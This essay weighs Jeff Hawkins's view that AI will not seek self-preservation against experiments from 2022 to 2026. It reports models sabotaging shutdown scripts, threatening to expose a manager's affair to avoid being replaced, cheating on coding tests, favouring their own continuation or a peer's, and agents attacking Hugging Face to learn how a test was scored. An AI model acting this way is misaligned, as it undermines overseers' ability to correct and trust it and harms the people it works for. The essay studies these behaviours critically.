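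The game partly supports Hawkins, because it describes a machine that pursues a goal and still accepts a later order to stop. But the machine accepts the order because its goal is to serve a person whose wishes it does not fully know. Designers would have to install that goal and keep the machine's confidence about those wishes at the right level, which is harder than adding brakes to a car.

### Hawkins's conversations with Harris and Fridman

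Hawkins defended his view in July 2021 on the podcast of Sam Harris, a writer who considers advanced AI an existential threat. In the episode, *The Future of Intelligence* (Harris, 2021), they discussed the alignment problem and the difference between a bad outcome and an existential risk. According to *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, a blog post about the episode, Harris argued that machines will think many times faster than people, so their makers will not be able to follow what happens inside them. He also argued that with so much complexity, there must be countless ways to create danger by accident.

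Hawkins answered that people with such fears do not understand what intelligence is, and confuse an intelligent machine with humans, who have often treated animals and one another badly. He expected something more like a smart computer, which would be harmless unless people "put some bad things in it". He also said he worried about the question a lot and did not want to do something stupid. His answer deals with malice, but Harris's argument was mainly about mistakes. The blogger makes a similar objection, noting that people often reason logically from the same principles to opposite conclusions, and asks how anyone could rule this out in a machine.

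Soon afterwards Hawkins discussed the disagreement with Lex Fridman, an AI researcher and podcaster, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Jeff Hawkins*. He said he noticed its cause when Harris used the word "intuition". Hawkins thought Harris was guessing, whereas he himself was talking about a mechanism that he was building and understood. He compared it to a computer, which he said will never decide to add another register (a small store inside the processor) to itself, whatever software people run on it.

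The comparison with a register is less reassuring than it sounds. A register is part of the hardware, which corresponds to the common circuit in Hawkins's theory, and what that circuit learns depends on its input. An engineer could therefore understand the circuit perfectly and still not know what a particular machine had learned to do. Fridman similarly said that engineers understood how Twitter's recommendation system worked but could not foresee how it would change society once millions of people used it. Hawkins agreed that nobody can predict every use of a technology but maintained that some things will not happen unless somebody makes them happen.

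Fridman also thought it would be useful if machines sometimes refused commands. Hawkins agreed and mentioned his car's brakes again. For him the question was whether a machine would ignore a command because it had come up with its own goals and did not care about people's purposes, not whether it would ever ignore one. This is more careful than his book, where he treats ignoring later requests as the fault itself. But it still leaves out the coffee robot, which ignores its owner to pursue a goal the owner gave it.

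### How likely is a machine that ignores later orders?

Hawkins is right that no sensible designer would ask for a machine that refuses to stop. He is probably also right that refusal is unlikely in machines that only carry out the latest instruction and do not plan far ahead, but he has not shown that it is unlikely in a machine that pursues a result over hours or weeks. To resist being stopped, the coffee robot needs only a goal, some foresight and a model of the world that includes the people who might interrupt it. Hawkins's Mars robots would need all three to do their work.

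His rhetorical question also assumes that designers choose a machine's motivations directly. Developers of language models mostly do not write goals into them. They reward some behaviours and discourage others, then test the result. A model could learn to resist interruption, without anyone intending it, because resisting helped it finish tasks in training.

Tests could reveal this, but a machine that understood its situation might obey while resistance was likely to fail. A long record of obedience would then be weaker evidence of how a machine with more power would behave. Tarsney raised the same difficulty about ordinary good behaviour. Hawkins's first condition therefore looks more like a common engineering failure than an unlikely event, though nobody can work out from theory how often it would happen. Researchers have since looked for it directly, and some AI systems have resisted shutdown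 in experiments.

### How likely is a machine that nobody can stop?

Hawkins's argument is stronger here, at least for now. In 2026 no AI system controls anything close to most of the world's communications, production or transport, and factories and power stations still need people.

But the argument depends on human caution rather than on anything about intelligence. Hawkins writes that no machine can take over the world's resources "unless we let it", and that people need to be as careful with machines as they are with one another. By 2026 companies were letting AI agents write and run code, read and send email, use web browsers and manage rented computers. Each company decides only about its own systems and has a commercial reason to grant them a little more access, since an agent that has to ask permission for everything saves less work. Machines could therefore end up with a large share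 of the world's resources without anyone deciding to hand them over.

In Hawkins's example of nuclear missiles, requiring two people to agree is a good safeguard because they are unlikely to make the same mistake at once. If each would wrongly agree to a launch one time in a hundred, and their mistakes are independent, both will do so one time in 10,000. But two copies of the same model might make the same mistake, in which case the second adds no protection and the chance of a wrongful launch stays at one in a hundred. Many businesses now use the same few models, so permissions that seem to be spread widely may be held by copies with the same fault.

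Hawkins's condition may also be stricter than necessary. A program that had spread like the replicators Zhou and Freeman describe could be very hard to stop even if it did not control the world's transport. Being hard to stop would not by itself allow it to destroy humanity, so Hawkins can fairly say that such a machine is not yet an existential threat.

Critics of Hawkins's confidence object that indigenous peoples also felt secure until foreigners arrived with better weapons. Hawkins sees some truth in this but answers that the invaders acted out of greed and a desire for fame and dominance, which are old-brain drives. He adds that bacteria and viruses caused most of the deaths, so "intelligence had an alibi". His reply is about motives, so it still depends on whether a machine could have a reason to resist people. If it could, the conquests are evidence against him, because small forces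 with better technology and local allies overthrew much larger societies.

Elsewhere in the book he argues that no machine will outperform people in every field, since there is too much to know and the world keeps changing. The invaders did not outperform their opponents in every field either; they knew much less about the land, the local languages and the crops. A machine would need an advantage only in whatever decided the conflict, such as breaking into computers or persuading people.

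Blackmail may require much less than Hawkins supposes. His examples are nuclear weapons and control of the internet because he is thinking of a machine that must deter all of humanity. An office agent about to be replaced might need to deter only the manager who made the decision, and it may already have access to that manager's email.

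## 2022 to 2026: do trained AI systems act to preserve themselves?

Researchers have now put language models in much the same position as that office agent. In other experiments, they have told models mid-task that they would be shut down, or asked them whether a better system should replace them. Some models resisted. These experiments are the closest tests yet of Hawkins's claim that a machine will not try to preserve itself unless designed to. They are hard to interpret because a model might resist for several reasons. It may have inferred that it cannot finish its task if people switch it off. It may be imitating how people and fictional machines behave under threat. Or it may have failed to identify which instruction to follow.

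### Why language models are a partial test

A language model has nothing that Hawkins would call an old brain, such as an amygdala or hypothalamus. It starts as a predictor, as an intelligent machine should under Hawkins's memory-prediction framework. If the wish to survive comes only from old-brain circuits or deliberate design, such a model should treat its own shutdown like any other event.

But a language model learns from text written by people, who do have old brains. To predict what a frightened or ambitious person will write next, it has to learn how such people behave. Hawkins's weather machine would have had no examples of such behavior to learn from.

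Developers also use reinforcement learning to reward the models for completing tasks, so a model that resists shutdown may do so because of that training rather than because it is good at predicting. Hawkins could reasonably say that its designers gave it motives, though they would not have intended a motive to resist shutdown.

Language models are not built on cortical principles, and Hawkins does not consider them intelligent, so the experiments mainly test the broader version of his claim.

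### A shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, which later ran the replication tests, reported in 2025 that some models interfered with a shutdown to keep working. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the full study, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model was told that its next request for a problem would trigger a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

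Thorstad does not find this surprising, since the models had orders to finish the problems and no reason to think the shutdown would do anything except interrupt them. He finds it more notable that clearer orders did not always work. When the user told the models to comply with a shutdown, the rate fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. When the user explained that they should comply even if it interfered with their task, Grok 4's rate was still 67 percent. It fell to 2 percent when the instructions put shutdown above every other instruction.

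Researchers at Google DeepMind then examined a similar set-up with their company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* gives the share of runs in which the model complied at once, out of 1,000 runs in each condition:

| What the researchers told the model | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the warning arrived | 7% |
| A shutdown warning may come, and you must comply | 84% |
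| Complying with shutdown matters more than any other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace you after we wipe you | 100% |
| Shut down now that you have finished the problems | 100% |

The 7 percent in the first row comes from a stricter measure of compliance than Palisade's. A model also failed if it first tried to hand in its answers early, so the other 93 percent of runs were not necessarily all sabotage. The researchers read what the model wrote to itself in the second condition. The reason it gave in every failure was that it needed to finish its main task, or at least keep the work it had done. In 89 percent of those failures, it also wrote that dealing with the shutdown message might be the real challenge.

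Given the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also stopped resisting, in 500 runs each. The researchers conclude that the models had resisted because it was unclear which of two orders took priority, and that this experiment is little evidence of a wish to survive. They see the danger as harm that neither the user nor the model intends.

A perfect score in 1,000 runs does not rule out rare failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 runs is:

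(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

This falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.3 percent, so any rate below that fits the result fairly well. At 0.3 percent, a company that issued a million such orders would see about 3,000 failures on average. The result also depended on the wording. Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than Google DeepMind's, even when Google DeepMind tried them in its own version of the test. Ordinary users will not have tuned their instructions in this way.

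One commenter on the post thought the team had missed the point. If a model reasons that a shutdown will stop it from finishing its task, the commenter argued, it is reasoning exactly as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts, and an explicit order merely outweighs that reasoning. Another commenter replied that this was convergence only in a narrow sense, since the model had one task and could see that one shutdown would end it, which is different from a general tendency, produced by training, to keep running whatever the task.

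The last row of the table shows that the models never resisted after finishing the problems. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted then too, so this counts strongly against a survival drive, as Hawkins would expect. But the result fits Omohundro's argument equally well, because his chess robot would also have no reason to resist once it had played all its games. The experiment separates self-preservation as a final goal from self-preservation as an instrumental goal, and it found no sign of the final goal.

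Thorstad uses his dog to illustrate a preference that gives way to a request. The dog picks up something disgusting on a walk and would rather eat it, but drops it when asked. A model can likewise prefer to finish its problems and still stop when clearly told to. Hawkins said much the same about himself when he discussed Russell's book. Most of the thirteen models complied once they had clear orders, but Grok 4 often did not, and nobody had designed it to ignore them.

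### Blackmail in a fictional company

Confusion about instructions is a weaker explanation for the results of Anthropic's 2025 experiment, "Agentic Misalignment". The researchers gave a model control of a fictional company's email, from which it could learn that a manager planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Models from many developers sometimes threatened to reveal the affair unless the manager cancelled the shutdown. Some did so even when the researchers had given them no goal that conflicted with the company's plans, and explicit instructions against such behaviour did not reliably prevent it. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96 percent of runs.

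The scenario was highly artificial. Its writers had put the affair, the deadline and the manager's authority into a short set of emails, so a good reader would almost certainly guess what was meant to happen next. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) notes that Anthropic had not seen such blackmail in practice.

Anthropic later investigated whether rewards during later training had encouraged the behaviour by mistake, or whether the model had picked it up from text during its first stage of training and later training had failed to remove it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, conclude that the text was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in good behaviour had consisted of conversations, so it had learned little about how to behave when it could take actions by itself. They think that in such cases the model treats its instructions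 as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it by acting as the AI in a science-fiction story might.

They give several pieces of evidence:

- They put a smaller model through a reduced version of the later training. Its rate of misconduct fell slightly and then levelled off, whereas harmful rewards should have made it rise.
- In a related scenario, about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.
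- They trained a model on invented stories about AIs that behave well. None of the stories dealt with blackmail, but the model's misconduct fell considerably. With a larger collection that also included documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, the blackmail rate dropped from 65 to 19 percent.

The effect of the name is the strongest evidence about the cause. A model playing a part would act differently depending on the part, whereas an agent that had merely worked out that a shutdown would defeat its goal would have the same reason to resist under any name. The stories are weaker evidence, because they might have taught the model principles that outweighed its reasoning about goals, whatever originally caused the blackmail.

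Hawkins's theory can account for this quite well, since a model that has learned to predict what threatened characters do may make threats itself. But his argument does not allow for a model doing so without anyone designing it to. In 2004 he expected that giving a machine humanlike emotions would take designers a lot of work. Anthropic instead had to work to remove behaviour that looked like such emotions.

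When the researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar situations, misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. A much smaller set of examples, in which the AI advised users on their own moral dilemmas, reduced misconduct just as much. This smaller set was also more likely to help in unfamiliar situations, because its examples looked nothing like the test.

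Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test. The later models are also more capable, which shows that blackmail is not an inevitable result of intelligence. But Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on very similar scenarios, and the final version of Sonnet 4.5 recognised the test so readily that its result is uninformative. The company accepts that its methods cannot yet rule out Claude choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

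### Emotion concepts inside a language model

Hawkins assigned fear and desire to the old brain, so a machine without one should be able to know about desperation without acting desperately. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, tested something close to this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They worked as follows:

1. They listed 171 words for emotions and had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who felt each one.
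2. They recorded the model's internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers, as it processed the stories. They averaged the activity for each emotion and subtracted the average for all the emotions. The remaining pattern, or "emotion vector", is what sets desperation, for example, apart from the rest.
3. They checked that the vectors responded to meaning and not just to words. In one test, a user mentioned taking a painkiller for back pain, and the researchers changed only the dose. The vectors reacted differently to safe and dangerous amounts.
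4. They added a small amount of a vector to the model's activity, or took some away, and watched what it did. Researchers call this steering.

They steered an early version of the model through a blackmail scenario, using changes equal to about 5 percent of the normal size of its activity:

| Change to the model's activity | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| More "desperate" | 72% |
| Less "calm" | 66% |
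| Less "desperate" | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% |

The effects depended on the specific emotion, not simply on whether it was pleasant. More happiness and more sadness both reduced blackmail. A little anger increased it, but a lot of anger reduced it, because the model then told the whole company about the affair and could no longer threaten the manager with revealing it.

Steering also changed how often the model cheated on programming tasks that it could not solve honestly. It cheated about 5 percent of the time when the researchers strongly suppressed desperation and about 70 percent of the time when they strongly increased it. In one example the model cheated without using any emotional language, so a supervisor reading only its words would have had no warning.

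As Sofroniew and colleagues say, none of this shows that Claude feels desperate. They also found no emotional state that persists in the model's activity the way hunger persists in an animal until it eats. The vectors follow whichever emotion matters at that point in the text, which may be the user's or a fictional character's. In this respect the vectors are closer to knowledge about emotions than to drives, and Hawkins always expected an intelligent machine to have such knowledge.

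The difficulty for Hawkins is that the knowledge affects what the model does. In his imagined conversation about the tigers, the neocortex mentions them calmly and the old brain supplies the fear. Claude has no such division. Its pattern for representing a desperate character also influences its own choices when it acts as the assistant. Artificial steering might exaggerate this influence, but even without steering, versions of the blackmail scenario that activated the "desperate" vector more strongly tended to produce more blackmail. The comparison covered only six versions, too few to measure the relationship precisely, though the steering shows that the vector can cause the behaviour.

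### Should a better system replace you?

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that, unlike the blackmail scenario, involves no obvious crime and is closer to a decision businesses really make. The researchers gave a model the test scores of two AI systems, one in use and one that might replace it. The possible replacement always had a higher average score, by up to five percentage points. The model had to choose which system to recommend in two trials with identical scores. In the first, the researchers told it that it was the system in use, and in the second that it was the replacement.

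Researchers gave 23 models 1,000 scenarios in which a new AI system could replace an old one. Each model gave advice in the role of the old system and again in the role of the new one. An unbiased model would give the same advice both times. The researchers recorded self-preservation bias when a model recommended keeping the old system while in its role, but installing the new one when the roles were reversed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed this bias in 3.5 percent of scenarios and a version of Grok 4 in 77.7 percent, and more than half the models were above 40 percent. The models with the strongest bias often invented drawbacks to switching when they were the old system, then dismissed the same drawbacks when they were the new one.

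The bias is real even in models with middling scores, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash at 27 percent. A model that tossed a coin each time would appear biased in a quarter of the scenarios (½ × ½ = ¼), but it would vote against itself in both roles just as often, and Migliarini and colleagues found this extremely rare.

It is much less clear that this bias has to do with survival. The models argued for whichever system the researchers had told them they were, including one that had not yet been installed. A lawyer can argue for different clients in the same way without caring about any of them. More reasoning also reduced the bias. The ordinary version of Qwen3-30B showed it in 76.6 percent of scenarios, while the version trained to reason at length showed it in 33.2 percent. If models favoured themselves because they had worked out that survival would serve some goal, more reasoning would probably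 strengthen the bias. The results look more like a habit of defending an assigned role, which a model can correct when it reasons about the question.

A company that asks its AI system whether to buy a new one gets equally bad advice in either case. The bias persisted even when keeping the old system created a security risk.

Example text can teach a model to argue for its own continuation. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes how researchers trained models on short answers that treated continued operation as worth protecting. In one example, the AI was asked whether it was alive. It said that it was not alive biologically, then explained that a shutdown would lose its unfinished work and what it had learned about its users. The researchers then tested the trained models in 36 new scenarios, each with up to eight exchanges, and the attitude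 carried over. One conversation scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation because the model argued openly for its continuation, although it neither refused an order nor deceived anyone. In this case people put the attitude in on purpose, as Hawkins says they must for a machine to have it. But training works the same way on sentences that nobody wrote for that purpose, such as those in a novel.

Researchers from the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses found in 2026 that some models would also act to prevent another model's shutdown, which they call "peer preservation". According to Fortune (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash did this for a model with which it had been on good terms. Google DeepMind had found in other tests that scheming for self-preservation almost disappeared when the instructions did not stress the importance of completing a task. But Song, one of the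 peer-preservation researchers, said that their team's instructions had not stressed this.

Another model's survival does not obviously help an agent with its own work, so reasoning from a goal is a less natural explanation for protecting it. The researchers suggested in a second Fortune report (2026) that the models might be following patterns in human writing, since people protect their families and sometimes strangers. They also considered a general reluctance to harm other agents as an explanation, which might be a good quality in a machine if it did not make the machine disobey.

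### Goals, imitation or confusion

The evidence for all these explanations has weaknesses. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 experiments on eight properties that could make an AI system hard to control. Three of them independently judged whether each experiment measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. They rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points towards it but has serious limitations. The rating does not mean that the danger is small. No experiment did well on whether its results would hold outside the laboratory, and they suspect that no experiment could responsibly do so for the most dangerous behaviour. The review covered only models released up to the middle of 2025,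 so it provides little evidence about the systems of late 2026.

Confusion about instructions would be the best explanation for Hawkins's argument because it involves no drive. It accounts for much of the resistance in the maths experiments, and clearer instructions often fix it. But it still weakens part of his case. Hawkins thought it improbable that a machine would accept its first request and ignore later ones. Three leading models did roughly this in about nine out of ten runs when their instructions were unclear, although nobody had designed them to.

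Reasoning from a goal also fits the maths experiments. The two explanations overlap because a model has to notice that a shutdown would interrupt its task before it can be unsure whether to put the shutdown or the task first. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* reports that Palisade's researchers suggested reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming might be partly responsible, since it rewards models for finishing tasks. If Anyone Builds It's *Will AIs have human-like emotions?* similarly says that "want-like behavior helps with winning". If the researchers are right, the tendency may grow as developers train models on longer tasks.

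Some evidence for this comes from outside planned experiments. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how a test they were taking would be scored, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Some risked failing their own tasks to help the group. These motives suggest that the agents were determined to get a high score, rather than concerned for themselves as an animal would be.

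If goal reasoning is the right explanation, Hawkins can still say that intelligence does not supply final goals, since the developers supplied the task, but not that a machine will have only the motives its designers chose. His weaker claim, that machines are unlikely to turn on humanity, holds up better. Thorstad points out that when a model resists shutdown to finish maths problems, this does not show that it would resist if its actions were leading to a catastrophe. A catastrophe would set back many goals, and a model may also give weight to what people want.

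Imitation of human writing is the best explanation for the effect of a model's name, and probably for much of the blackmail. It also fits how models argue for an assigned role and protect their peers. In one sense this supports Hawkins, since fear and the wish to survive would still have come from the old brains of the people who wrote the text. But his argument overlooks that a machine can acquire such behaviour without an artificial amygdala, and without its developers wanting it to have emotions, if they train it on what people have written and then let it act.

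Hawkins could answer that imitating a drive is different from having one, just as an actor who plays a murderer doesn't want to kill anyone. That is a good answer about what the model feels, but it matters less for safety, because a model that only imitates a drive can still send a real threat if it has access to a company's email. Imitation may be easier to correct than a true drive, as Anthropic's work with stories suggests. It may also be less predictable, because the behaviour depends on which character the situation leads the model to imitate.

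More than one explanation can also apply at once. A model might learn from novels how a threatened character reasons, then apply that reasoning to a goal it acquired through reinforcement learning when its orders are unclear. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, however. Clearer orders help if the model is confused, and better examples help if it is imitating what it has read. If it resists because resistance would actually help it reach its goal, developers have to change the goal or give it a stronger reason to accept correction.

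To separate imitation from goal reasoning cleanly, researchers would need a capable machine that had never learned from human writing. The machines Hawkins wants to build, which learn by moving about and touching things, could meet that requirement. If engineers gave such a machine a goal that took days to reach, and it understood what its power switch did, they could test whether it would let them turn it off.
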